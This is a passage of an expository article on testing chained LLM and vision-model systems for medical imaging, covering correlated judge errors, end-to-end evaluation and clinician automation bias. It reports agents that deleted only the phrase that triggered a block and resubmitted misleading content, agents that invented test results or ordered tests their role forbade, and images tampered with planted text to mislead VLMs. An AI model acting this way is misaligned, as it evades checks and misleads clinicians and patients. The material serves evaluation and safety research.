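$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

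where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the correlation. This matches the figure that Hossain and colleagues give. However large *n* becomes, the result stays below 1/0.21, or about 4.8, so even a hundred such judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

Using a reviewer from another company doesn't remove the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Reid and colleagues cite research on more than 350 LLMs in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match only a third of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between LLMs and a different type of automatic judge. A reviewer may also be biased,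 since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that LLM judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

None of these four results comes from medical images, so the exact correlations may not carry over.

### Comparing two answers

Comparing two answers takes less work than reviewing them because a program only has to check whether they match. In *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 and Claude 3 answered the same questions about chest X-rays. When they agreed, they were right 91.3% of the time on one dataset and 77.6% on another. Agreement is useful evidence, but on the second dataset more than one in five of the answers they agreed on were wrong.

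What agreement is worth also depends on the finding. *CheXthought* (2026) compared three recent VLMs with human readers of chest X-rays:

| Finding | Two models disagree | A model and a human disagree | Two humans disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 52.9% | 38.4% | 30.8% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 20.9% | 34.0% | 37.6% |
| No finding | 24.4% | 44.1% | 26.4% |

Comparing two of these models would raise an alarm for atelectasis in about half of all cases. For "no finding", the models agreed with each other about as often as humans did, but they often disagreed with the humans. This could be dangerous, because when both models miss a finding, the comparison gives the clinician no reason to look again. The human readers weren't always right either, so although the table shows where the models agree, it can't show how often they make the same error.

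Hospitals can also use comparison to check a product whose internal workings they can't see. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) describes a group of models that runs beside a commercial detector for bleeding in the brain and estimates how far a radiologist can trust the detector's result on each scan. The group doesn't need the correct diagnosis to make this estimate.

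### Stopping and asking a person

After a warning, the system can try again, delete the statement, or stop and pass the case to a person. Trying again may not fix the error. In Eminovic and colleagues' test, a serious error remained in 24% of the tasks in which a check had correctly blocked an entry. Some agents removed only the phrase that had triggered the block and resubmitted the misleading content.

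Asking a person differs from AgentAsk's questions because the person may know something that none of the agents do. Eminovic and colleagues recommend asking for human confirmation before an agent closes a task. In their test, 45% of the serious errors arose when agents wrote the entry and 55% when they reported the task as complete. None arose while agents were reading records, so a hospital can concentrate its checks on the other two steps.

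False alarms limit how often a system can do this. Elina advises running a new contract in a warning mode first, so that work continues while staff see what the system would have stopped. This seems essential given her own results for hospital triage.

### Two wrong answers from one image

Comparisons and most visual checks depend on the components making errors independently. Suppose two components each answer a yes/no question wrongly for 20% of X-rays. If their errors are independent, exactly one is wrong in 32% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so a comparison catches 32 of every 36 faulty cases, or 89%. Now suppose that poor images make both fail together in 15% of cases, while each is still wrong in 20% overall. Exactly one is then wrong in only 10% of cases, so the comparison catches 10 of every 25 faulty cases, or 40%. Testing the components separately would not reveal this drop,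 because each one's error rate is unchanged.

Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, measured this effect in a system that decides whether a skin lesion is cancerous. They tampered with 344 photographs by planting misleading text in them. Two parts of the system, which they call channels, then gave an answer:

- The tool channel outlines the lesion and searches 1,609 other photographs for the five most similar. Its answer is the most common diagnosis among them.
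- The reasoning channel is a VLM that examines the photograph, takes the search results into account and makes the final decision.

Both channels depend on the tampered photograph, and the VLM also receives the tool channel's evidence. The check compares their two answers. Let *p*₂ be the share of cases in which only the tool channel is wrong, *p*₃ the share in which only the reasoning channel is wrong and *p*₄ the share in which both are wrong and agree. The recall of the check, meaning the share of faulty cases it catches, is

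$$R = \frac{p_2 + p_3}{p_2 + p_3 + p_4}$$

When only two answers are possible, two wrong channels always agree, so the formula needs no term for cases in which both are wrong and disagree. Adjusting the comparison cannot raise *R*, because the *p*₄ cases contain no mismatch to detect.

Paul and colleagues tried the tool channel in two orders. It either cropped the photograph to the lesion before searching, or searched with the full photograph:

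| | Crop first | Search with full photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one channel wrong (*p*₂ + *p*₃) | about 22% | about 46% |
| Both wrong and agreeing (*p*₄) | 55% | 35% |
| Joint errors as a share of faulty cases | 71% | 43% |
| Most that the check can catch (*R*) | 29% | 57% |

For the crop-first order, the calculation is 22 / (22 + 55), or about 29%. Both columns used the same models, photographs and tampering. Searching with the full photograph shrinks the planted text so much that it barely affects the search model, so the tool channel stays correct more often. Cropping first keeps the text large enough to mislead both channels.

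At least one channel was wrong in about 77% of cases with the crop-first order and 81% with the other. The second order made many more faults visible but didn't prevent them. On untampered photographs, the two versions had almost identical balanced accuracy (77.2% and 76.6%), so a developer who compared only accuracy would have no reason to prefer either.

A low *R* can also come from channels that are wrong very often, without any shared cause. The published figures allow a rough separation of the two explanations. With the full photograph, the reasoning channel was wrong in 73% of cases and the tool channel in about 43%. Independent errors at those rates would coincide in about 31% of cases, close to the 35% that occurred. For the crop-first order, the two error rates add up to about 132%, so independent errors would coincide in at most 44% of cases. They coincided in 55%, so here the channels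 clearly did fail together more often than chance would explain.

The search results explain part of the link between the two channels' errors. When Paul and colleagues stopped giving these results to the VLM, joint errors in the crop-first order fell from 55% to 38%. The rest of the link is consistent with a fault in the photograph that affects both channels directly.

### When the wrong answer is stable

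Another common check is to run a model several times and trust an answer that keeps coming back. Paul and colleagues ran each case five times and counted a wrong answer as stable if it appeared at least four times:

| Photographs | VLM in a single pass | Agent, full photograph | Agent, crop first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Tampered | 29% | 38% | 44% |
| Blurred or compressed | 18% | 19% | 19% |

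The tools made the tampering more harmful. Compared with the originals, stable wrong answers rose by 23 percentage points in the single pass and by 39 points, 1.7 times as much, in the crop-first agent. In the agent that searched with the full photograph, they rose 1.43 times as much as in the single pass. The VLM's stated confidence was no use as a warning either, since it still averaged 0.86 in the crop-first agent even though most of the answers were wrong.

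Under ordinary blur and compression, the amplification factor was 1.17 for both agents, with confidence intervals that included 1, so there was no clear amplification. Poor images still more than tripled the number of stable wrong answers in both agents. The agents did about as badly as the single pass, and their tools did not correct the problem.

Paul and colleagues then combined the comparison with a few simple measurements of the image, such as its sharpness. The system reran suspicious cases without the search results and declined to answer if the new answer wasn't stable. With the full photograph, it answered 82% of cases, and the share of its answers that were stable but wrong fell from 38% to 16%. With the crop-first order, it answered 88%, and that share fell only from 44% to 40%. When the crop-first system declined more cases and answered only 70%, 36% of its answers were still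 stable but wrong, compared with 11% for the other order. Passing doubtful cases to a person therefore catches errors only if the checks flag them.

The study used two VLMs with 7 billion parameters each, which are small by current standards, and larger models may be harder to mislead. It also tested only yes/no decisions. With six possible diagnoses, two wrong channels could disagree, so the comparison might catch more errors, but Paul and colleagues didn't test this. They report joint errors only for tampered photographs, so the 29% and 57% don't apply to ordinary poor images. The effect of the order did recur on 309 photographs from Argentina, with joint errors in 49% and 31% of cases. Nobody has shown the same pattern with X-rays, although the formula holds for any yes/no comparison.

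### What makes a check more independent

The strongest check uses evidence that doesn't come from the same image. In the invented case, an ultrasound scan of the chest could confirm the fluid even if the X-ray were defective. Paul and colleagues suggest using provenance records or an earlier human assessment for the same reason, but they didn't test either. Other data can also be wrong, like the misleading letters in the radiology simulation, so the check should report a conflict rather than automatically accept the newer source.

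A model from another family is easier to add, and it may avoid some errors that come from one company's training. But models from different companies also make correlated errors, which suggests that the benefit is limited. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in which one agent invented a list of 93 contacts. An agent from another company then created an empty file with a matching name, and the group treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list.

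A fixed rule can be more independent than a second model, even when it examines the same image, because it tests for something different. The combined check in the dermatology study flagged only 11% of the joint errors in the crop-first order. A separate program that looks for text in the photograph found 87% of them, while flagging about 5% of clean photographs. The program makes no judgment about cancer that the planted text could change. It would not catch faults other than text, so a hospital needs different rules for different defects, such as a missing part of the chest or the wrong body part.

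Returning to the source image helps catch errors made after the image was taken, such as an agent mistaking a wire for a chest drain. The reviewer should fetch the image directly from the archive, in case the orchestrator has passed on the wrong X-ray.

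## Testing the whole system instead of its parts

A component that does well when a hospital tests it separately may do worse with the inputs it gets in the invented chain. An end-to-end test runs complete cases through the whole system and scores the result that reaches the clinician.

### A team of winners that lost

Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, compared the two ways of testing. At Stanford, they used the records of 2,400 patients who had come to an emergency department with acute abdominal pain. Every patient had one of four conditions: appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). The researchers divided the diagnosis into three tasks:

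1. Gathering information, by choosing physical examinations, laboratory tests and scans.
2. Interpreting the laboratory results, by labelling each value high, normal or low.
3. Ranking the possible diagnoses.

The system started with the patient's history and had to request everything else. When an agent requested a CT scan, it received the written report. No model in the study processed an image, so the study tested how agents request and pass on text.

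The researchers used 20 cases to write the prompts and split the other 2,380 in half. On one half, eight LLMs each did all three tasks alone. GPT-4o ranked first for gathering information, GPT-4.1 for interpreting laboratory results and Gemini 2.0 Flash for diagnosis. The researchers then built a "Best of Breed" system that gave each task to the model that had ranked first for it. They tested this system, 25 other multi-agent systems and the eight single agents on the other 1,190 cases.

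Best of Breed diagnosed 67.7% of patients correctly. The leading multi-agent system reached 77.4%, with Gemini 2.0 Flash gathering and interpreting the information and GPT-4o making the diagnosis. This comparison is a little unfair to Best of Breed, because the researchers picked the leader after seeing the results. But the median of the other 25 teams was 73.2%, more than five points better, and seven of the eight single agents also beat Best of Breed.

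Multi-agent systems outperformed single agents much more often on the steps leading to a diagnosis than on the diagnosis itself. Comparing each of the 26 multi-agent systems with each of the eight single agents gives 208 pairs. The multi-agent system gathered information better in 78.4% of these pairs and interpreted laboratory results better in 87.5%, but it diagnosed more patients correctly in only 52.9%.

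### Why the best parts made a poor team

Bedi and colleagues mainly blame poor compatibility between models. Models from different families format and interpret text differently, so information may get lost when one passes text to another. In support, they report that teams of three different models had a median accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 74.3% for teams that used one model throughout and 74.8% for teams with two.

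The published results for individual teams suggest a simpler explanation. The table shows what happened when one part of Best of Breed changed, with two other teams for comparison:

| Gathers information | Interprets results | Makes the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.8% |
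| GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 | 71.9% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | 77.4% |

Replacing GPT-4o as the gatherer helped most, even though the new teams still combined three different models. All seven teams with GPT-4o as the gatherer scored between 67.4% and 71.9%, including the team that used GPT-4o for everything and so had no mismatch between model families. Of the other 19 teams, 15 scored higher than all seven. Four of the six teams with three different models used GPT-4o as the gatherer, which probably explains much of the six teams' low median score.

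GPT-4o won the gathering task because of how the researchers scored it. They divided coverage, the share of guideline-recommended types of test that an agent requested, by the average number of tests per patient. On the second half of the cases, the scores for Best of Breed and the leading team were

$$\frac{0.46}{3.62} \approx 0.13 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.71}{6.47} \approx 0.11$$

Best of Breed has the better score only because it ordered so few tests, fewer than half of the recommended types. Across all 34 systems, this score had almost no correlation with diagnostic accuracy.

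The researchers had tried to prevent this by requiring coverage above 0.5. GPT-4o's coverage was 0.64 when they selected it. On the second half of the cases, its coverage was 0.52 when it worked alone and 0.46 in the Best of Breed team they had selected it for, which is below the requirement. The paper doesn't explain the drop.

The ranking for diagnosis had a similar problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked first when it could order its own tests, but in the team it had to rely on the tests GPT-4o had ordered. In 165 of the 1,190 cases (13.9%), it tried to order more tests, which its role didn't allow, and it invented test results just as often. The leading team invented results in five cases. Best of Breed was wrong in 174 cases that the leading team got right, and 81 of these involved invented results.

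One agent left gaps and the other filled them with made-up information. But the cause may have less to do with different model families than with ranking each model under conditions that no longer held in the team. A hospital can avoid this by testing each candidate in the role it will have, with the other components' actual output. In the invented case, a record-retrieval agent that scores best on a test for short summaries might leave out the drug that the patient stopped taking.

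The study was limited to patients from one hospital who each had one of four known conditions. Working alone, the model o3-mini ordered almost no tests and still diagnosed 63.5% of patients correctly, so the patient history revealed much of the answer. The models are also old, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how current systems perform, but the flaw in the selection method could affect any generation of models.

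### The same model, alone or in a team

The study also includes a comparison that its authors don't emphasise. Each of the eight models worked both as a single agent and as a team of three copies, one for each task:

| Model | One agent | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.1% | 75.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.6% | 75.9% |
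| Llama 3.3 | 74.0% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.4% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.0% | 54.0% |

Splitting the job helped four models and hurt four. It helped o3-mini most, presumably because an agent whose only task is to order tests is more likely to order them.

Results for newer models are also mixed. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, on clinical text, both alone and in three team designs. Teams scored higher than the single model in 23 of 36 comparisons, though often only slightly. DeepSeek's accuracy on exam questions, for example, rose from 87.5% alone to 89.5% with its best team design.

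The researchers also split each written explanation into separate claims and checked them against the source or medical references. The teams' rate of unsupported or contradictory claims differed clearly from the single model's in 12 of the 36 comparisons. It was lower in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and higher in eight, spread over the other three models. Chance could easily explain one or two such differences, but not all 12. A team can therefore give better answers with worse explanations, which matters if the clinician uses the explanation to decide whether to trust the answer.

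Adding agents didn't reduce hallucinations. When the researchers enlarged a panel of GPT-5.4-mini agents from three to seven, the share of hallucinated claims went from 13.1% to 13.6%. The model's ability to correct itself seems to matter more than the number of agents. Teamwork helped only the model that reduced its hallucinations most after the researchers pointed them out.

A team may do better for reasons other than its discussion. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, point out that a single model can also improve when it answers several times and a program combines the answers. A fair comparison would give both designs the same computing budget. In their own test on difficult published cases, the team's final report scored higher than the main specialist agent's first opinion on all five shared criteria. But the final report had also gone through extra rounds of review,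 so this comparison can't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of the additional work.

*MedMASLab* (2026) tested four sizes of one VLM and suggests that the benefit of using a team of agents may level off or shrink as the model grows. The data support this only weakly, since the benefit was largest at 7 billion parameters on one benchmark but at 32 billion on another. *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation* (2025) found that a single agent could perform as well as a team at resolving conflicts between a patient's medications, although the team did better in certain cases.

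Fan and colleagues also found in their review that teams had no consistent advantage over strong single models. In MedAgentAudit, the six team designs made almost no difference on average.

### What tools add, and what they cost

A tool-using system has a better argument for chaining, since its tools can supply information that the language model lacks. Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, tested this with OpenManus, an open-source agent that can search the web, run code and edit files. It used Llama-4 as its language model, so the fairest comparison is with Llama-4 alone. The table gives the best version of the agent for each task, with the average tokens and time per case:

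| Task | Llama-4 | Agent | Tokens, Llama-4 | Tokens, agent | Time, Llama-4 | Time, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated consultations | 51.4% | 60.3% | 14,576 | 168,957 | 32 s | 69 s |
| Hard exam questions | 23.2% | 30.3% | 276 | 29,150 | 0.1 s | 20 s |
| Consultations, image given at the start | 25.0% | 27.5% | 25,136 | 206,124 | 29 s | 89 s |
| Consultations, image on request | 30.0% | 29.2% | 17,055 | 209,535 | 29 s | 71 s |
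| Very hard questions with images | 10.3% | 15.5% | 2,129 | 20,022 | 5 s | 13 s |

Only the gain on the hard exam questions was statistically significant. In the last row, the agent got nine of 58 questions right and Llama-4 got six, so the 50% improvement amounts to three questions.

In the three image tasks, the agent had an extra tool for analysing medical images. Without it, the agent was right in only 19.2% of one type of consultation and 17.5% of the other, well below Llama-4 alone. The image tool therefore mostly recovered accuracy that the rest of the agent had lost. Liu and colleagues think their image tool was poor, so a strong specialised vision model might do better.

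The agent also hallucinated, assuming answers the patient had never given or inventing test results. According to the abstract, safeguards removed 89.9% of these hallucinations. That figure appears to compare the 1,516 hallucinations in the original agent with the 155 that still mattered in an improved version, which made fewer to begin with. The improved version's filter blocked 814 of 986 hallucinations, or about 83%. At least one still got through in roughly a third of the consultations, but diagnostic accuracy was no lower in these. The researchers suggest this may be because the hallucinations led the agent to collect more information.

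### Three designs for the same brain scans

Erdur and colleagues, whose agents mistook an empty brain scan for a complete response, designed their study to compare architectures. They gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 24 tools for preparing MRI scans, outlining tumours and measuring them. Each model worked in three designs:

- A single agent has all the tools.
- In the hand-off design, three specialist agents handle preparation, segmentation and analysis. Each passes control to the next along with the full history of the case.
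- In the agents-as-tools design, the same specialists call one another like tools, with a formatted request and response instead of the full history.

One set of tasks concerned a single scan, and another asked for changes between scans. A third set, with 30 cases, asked for the RANO treatment category. The table shows the share of correct answers:

| Task | Model | Single agent | Hand-offs | Agents as tools |
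|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scan | GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 95.6% | 92.2% |
| One scan | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.6% | 96.5% | 85.8% |
| One scan | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.7% | 98.4% | 93.2% |
| Changes over time | GPT-5.4 | 90.9% | 92.5% | 88.9% |
| Changes over time | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.4% | 91.4% | 81.2% |
| Changes over time | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.6% | 90.7% | 85.9% |
| RANO category | GPT-5.4 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 76.7% |
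| RANO category | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| RANO category | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.3% | 86.7% | 73.3% |

The scores of the hand-off design and the single agent never differed by more than about three points, which is one patient in the RANO task. The hand-off design used fewer tokens because each specialist received descriptions of only its own tools. With GPT-5.4, a single-scan case needed about 16,600 input tokens, compared with 21,500 for the single agent. Liu and colleagues found the opposite, but this result shows that a chain doesn't have to use more tokens than a single agent if both use the same tools.

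Agents as tools did worse in every row. They repeated preparation steps, such as removing the skull from an image after it had already been removed, and the altered image then spoiled the segmentation. A specialist that receives only a short request may lack information about earlier processing. Formatted messages may still be useful, but they have to include the image's processing history.

In all three designs, the images stayed on the hospital's computers and the language models received only text and file references, so they never interpreted a scan directly. The study shows that one agent with good tools can do about as well as a team, but it didn't test whether tools are better than direct reading.

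The best evidence on direct reading of three-dimensional scans is still the LesionAgent study, in which Claude Opus 5.5 did far better with specialised models than with images alone. This is a good reason to keep those models in the chain, but the case for adding more language agents is much weaker. A recent VLM may read ordinary X-rays well, so a hospital should compare any proposed chain with its strongest model working alone on the same X-ray and patient history. A chain that does no better isn't worth using, because it adds more ways to fail.

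### What a sound test contains

Scoring only the final answer would hide much of what went wrong in these studies. Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, argue that a correct diagnosis reached through excessive or badly ordered procedures isn't equivalent to one reached efficiently and according to guidelines. They want tests to also check whether each action makes sense at that point and whether the system avoids unsafe steps and unnecessary tests and costs.

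For the invented case, a full test could include:

| What to test | Example |
|---|---|
| Final outcome | Does the draft correctly describe the effusion, its growth and the abandoned heart failure drug? |
| Intermediate results | Are both measurements right, and does each belong to the right X-ray? |
| Injected faults | Does the system notice if the archive returns another patient's X-ray? |
| Missing information | If there is no earlier X-ray, does the draft say so, or does it invent a comparison? |
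| Cost | How much computing, waiting time, extra imaging and correction by the clinician does the report require? |
| Updates | Do the same cases still come out right after a component changes? |

Testers need to check final answers as well as intermediate steps, because a test of tool calls alone would miss mistakes made by the tools themselves. In the brain-scan study, GPT-5.4 in the hand-off design made exactly the right tool calls in 64 workflows, but tool mistakes still led to errors in 17 of the final answers.

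To find out which component causes an error, testers can save the output of every component and replace them one at a time. Jang and colleagues kept the other agents' saved texts and had GPT-5.4-mini write the final answer in place of the original model. The share of claims that contradicted the references fell from 9.3% to 4.3%. Since everything else stayed the same, the improvement must have come from the new model.

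Injecting faults is useful because real ones may be too rare to appear in a small test. As with false tool results, testers should also run each case without the fault. To test for missing information, they should remove one item at a time and count how often the system sensibly asks for help and how often it invents a replacement. Best of Breed would have failed such a test before anyone calculated its diagnostic accuracy.

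Cost figures can mislead when reported without outcomes. The laboratory tests that Best of Breed ordered would have cost about $14 per patient at Medicare rates, compared with about $50 for the leading team, but Best of Breed also missed many diagnoses.

Two doctors can also treat the same patient differently and both be right. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues therefore recommend that panels of clinicians define a range of acceptable actions instead of one perfect sequence. They warn that developers may optimise a system for the benchmark's measures without making it more useful. The ratio used to select GPT-4o had this weakness, because an agent could raise it by ordering too few tests.

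The number of cases matters too, especially for serious errors. If a system makes none in *n* independent cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true error rate is roughly

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 cases without an error, the system's true error rate could still be as high as 3%. A hospital would need about 3,000 error-free cases to bring that limit down to one in a thousand. It should also run some cases repeatedly, since an agent can take different steps from the same starting point.

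### Testing again after an update

A test result applies to the version that the hospital tested. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating systems that act over several steps. Only 14 were mainly about whether evidence remains valid over time, compared with 105 on how well a system behaves in a test. Two thirds of the papers used simulated environments and about a fifth used real ones.

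Mirto and colleagues describe several ways evidence can go out of date. The language model, a tool, or the hospital's patients and routines may change, or the system may store outdated information in its memory. In one invented example, an agent advises a patient after an operation using kidney results that are 105 minutes old, although the hospital's limit is 60 minutes. The database returns a valid record, the classifier meets its accuracy target and the message reads well, so each component can pass its own test while the advice is unsafe.

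An update that improves one component can make the whole chain perform worse. Suppose the hospital in the invented case installs a new classifier that separates X-rays with and without effusion more accurately, but gives lower scores overall. A typical effusion that used to score 0.7 now scores 0.45. If the orchestrator still ignores everything below 0.5, the chain will miss more effusions than before. Testing the classifier alone would show an improvement, because it ranks the X-rays better.

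The hospital should therefore keep a fixed set of complete cases, run the old and new versions of the whole system on them, and look at every case whose result changes, as well as the average. In the Stanford study, the leading team correctly diagnosed 174 patients whom Best of Breed got wrong. It was right about only 116 more patients overall, so it must have got 58 wrong whom Best of Breed got right. A hospital replacing Best of Breed with the leading team would have to check whether any of those 58 new errors were particularly dangerous.

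This testing takes time, so it makes sense to decide beforehand what triggers it. A new model version, prompt, tool or record format should require at least a run of the fixed cases. The hospital also needs a contract that requires the vendor to give notice before changing a model. A changed score scale can harm patients even when regulators' rules on updates don't require another test.

### Trials with patients

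Even a thorough test on past cases can't show that patients do better. As of late 2026, there was no known published prospective trial, randomised or not, in which a system that chains language and vision models was used in patient care. Yan and colleagues included newly enrolled patients in their stroke research, but they tested treatment recommendations, not whether patients recovered better.

*Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (2026) reports a randomised study in which 100 medical students practised either with simulated patients and tutors played by LLM agents or with a structured exercise without LLMs. Practising with the agents improved the students' final examination scores, especially for communication and history taking, but made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy.

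*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports the closest large trial with real patients, though it doesn't describe the LLM assistance it tested as a chained system. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 primary care facilities in Kenya to work with or without the assistance, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients in the LLM group and 2.0% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the LLM (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial found no clear difference. An independent review of adverse events found no sign that the assistance had harmed patients.

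Such a trial has to be large because the outcome is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, the number of patients in each group would have to be about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,\big[0.020 \times 0.980 + 0.015 \times 0.985\big]}{(0.020 - 0.015)^2} \approx 10{,}800$$

and more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. A trial of a chained imaging system could be smaller if it measured something more common, such as missed findings or the time until treatment starts. It would also have to keep the system's version fixed, or record every update, so that the result applies to a system that a hospital can actually install.

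## What clinicians can check, and what they miss

Without trials in patient care, a hospital that installs a chained system relies heavily on the clinician who signs the draft. In the invented case, that clinician is an emergency doctor with a breathless patient and a well-written paragraph about an effusion. The doctor can catch an error only if there is something to check the paragraph against and enough time to do so.

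### Four points at which a person can check

Agents change the user's job from asking questions to setting limits, approving actions and reviewing intermediate work, according to Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* In the invented case, a person could check the chain at four points. The times below are guesses that show the proportions, not measurements:

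| When | What the clinician must see | Time | What this can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a tool runs | The planned action, with the patient, examination and date | 10 seconds per action | An order for the wrong patient, or an unnecessary scan |
| At an intermediate result | Both X-rays side by side, with dates, outlines and areas | 30 seconds | Swapped measurements, or an outline around something other than fluid |
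| At the final draft | The draft, both X-rays and the medication history | 2 minutes | A wrong or missing statement, such as no mention of the abandoned drug |
| Later, in a sample of cases | All of the above, the log and the patient's later course | 10 minutes per case | A fault that keeps recurring |

The chain calls the classifier twice, the segmentation model twice and the record-retrieval agent once. Approving all five calls would take less than a minute, but the doctor would have to keep returning to the screen. An unnecessary classifier call does little harm, so it makes more sense to require approval only for actions that affect the patient or are hard to undo, such as ordering another X-ray. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) recommends explicit permissions, human checkpoints at defined steps and a way to reverse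 important actions, but it is an opinion article and didn't test these measures.

Checking the intermediate result is quick because the doctor compares one picture with another. If the larger outline is on the new X-ray but the screen gives its area as 9 cm², the swap is easy to notice. In the final draft, the same swap appears only as a wrong number in a plausible sentence. Reading the draft might take 20 seconds, and the rest of the two minutes is spent opening the X-rays and the medication history, which a hurried doctor will probably skip. Patil and colleagues similarly warn that AI-written visit notes can omit important negative findings, add unsupported details or confuse the timing of events if clinicians review them too quickly.

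Later sampling can't protect the patient whose report was wrong, but it can reveal a recurring fault. If a share *q* of reports contains a serious error and the hospital rechecks *n* reports, the chance of finding at least one error is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

if the reviewers recognise every error they encounter. With an error in 1% of reports and a sample of 50, this is about 39%. The hospital would therefore have a better chance of finding a problem if it also selected cases in which a later scan or diagnosis contradicted the report.

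### Radiologists with a wrong suggestion

A clinician who looks at the X-ray can still miss the error because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough scrutiny. This bias can lead people to abandon a correct judgement, just as agents do when a tool returns a false result.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known radiology experiment on whether clinicians catch AI errors. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

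| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, inexperienced radiologists correctly rated only two or three of the 12 mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. Very experienced radiologists correctly rated five or six, but still got more than half wrong on average.

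These figures don't show exactly how much harm the suggestions did. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers didn't compare the results with readings done without AI, so some of the 12 mammograms may have been difficult anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, so the experiment wasn't a test of a real product. The system's 30% error rate was also high. A more accurate system would give radiologists fewer wrong suggestions, but they might then be less alert when one appeared.

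*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study of brain scans, includes the missing comparison, because its nine readers assessed 20 cases both with and without AI. In some cases, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with the false mark. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. This suggests that experienced readers can resist some false findings, but the study is too small to overturn the mammography result.

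A wrong suggestion can also make radiologists look less carefully. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes research in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed they looked at these cancers less often and for less time. In the invented chain, if both vision models miss a small collapsed lung, the doctor may spend less time on the part of the X-ray where it would be visible.

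### Doctors with wrong advice from a language model

An LLM gives a doctor a written argument as well as a rating, and two recent trials tested what happens when that argument is wrong. The first, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the original recommendations, while the rest received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

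Reviewers scored the diagnoses, supporting evidence and proposed next steps without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This average difference includes the three cases in which both groups received unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

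About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read a flawed recommendation may have been even larger. The trial shows that neither training nor the freedom to ignore the advice is enough protection. It had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

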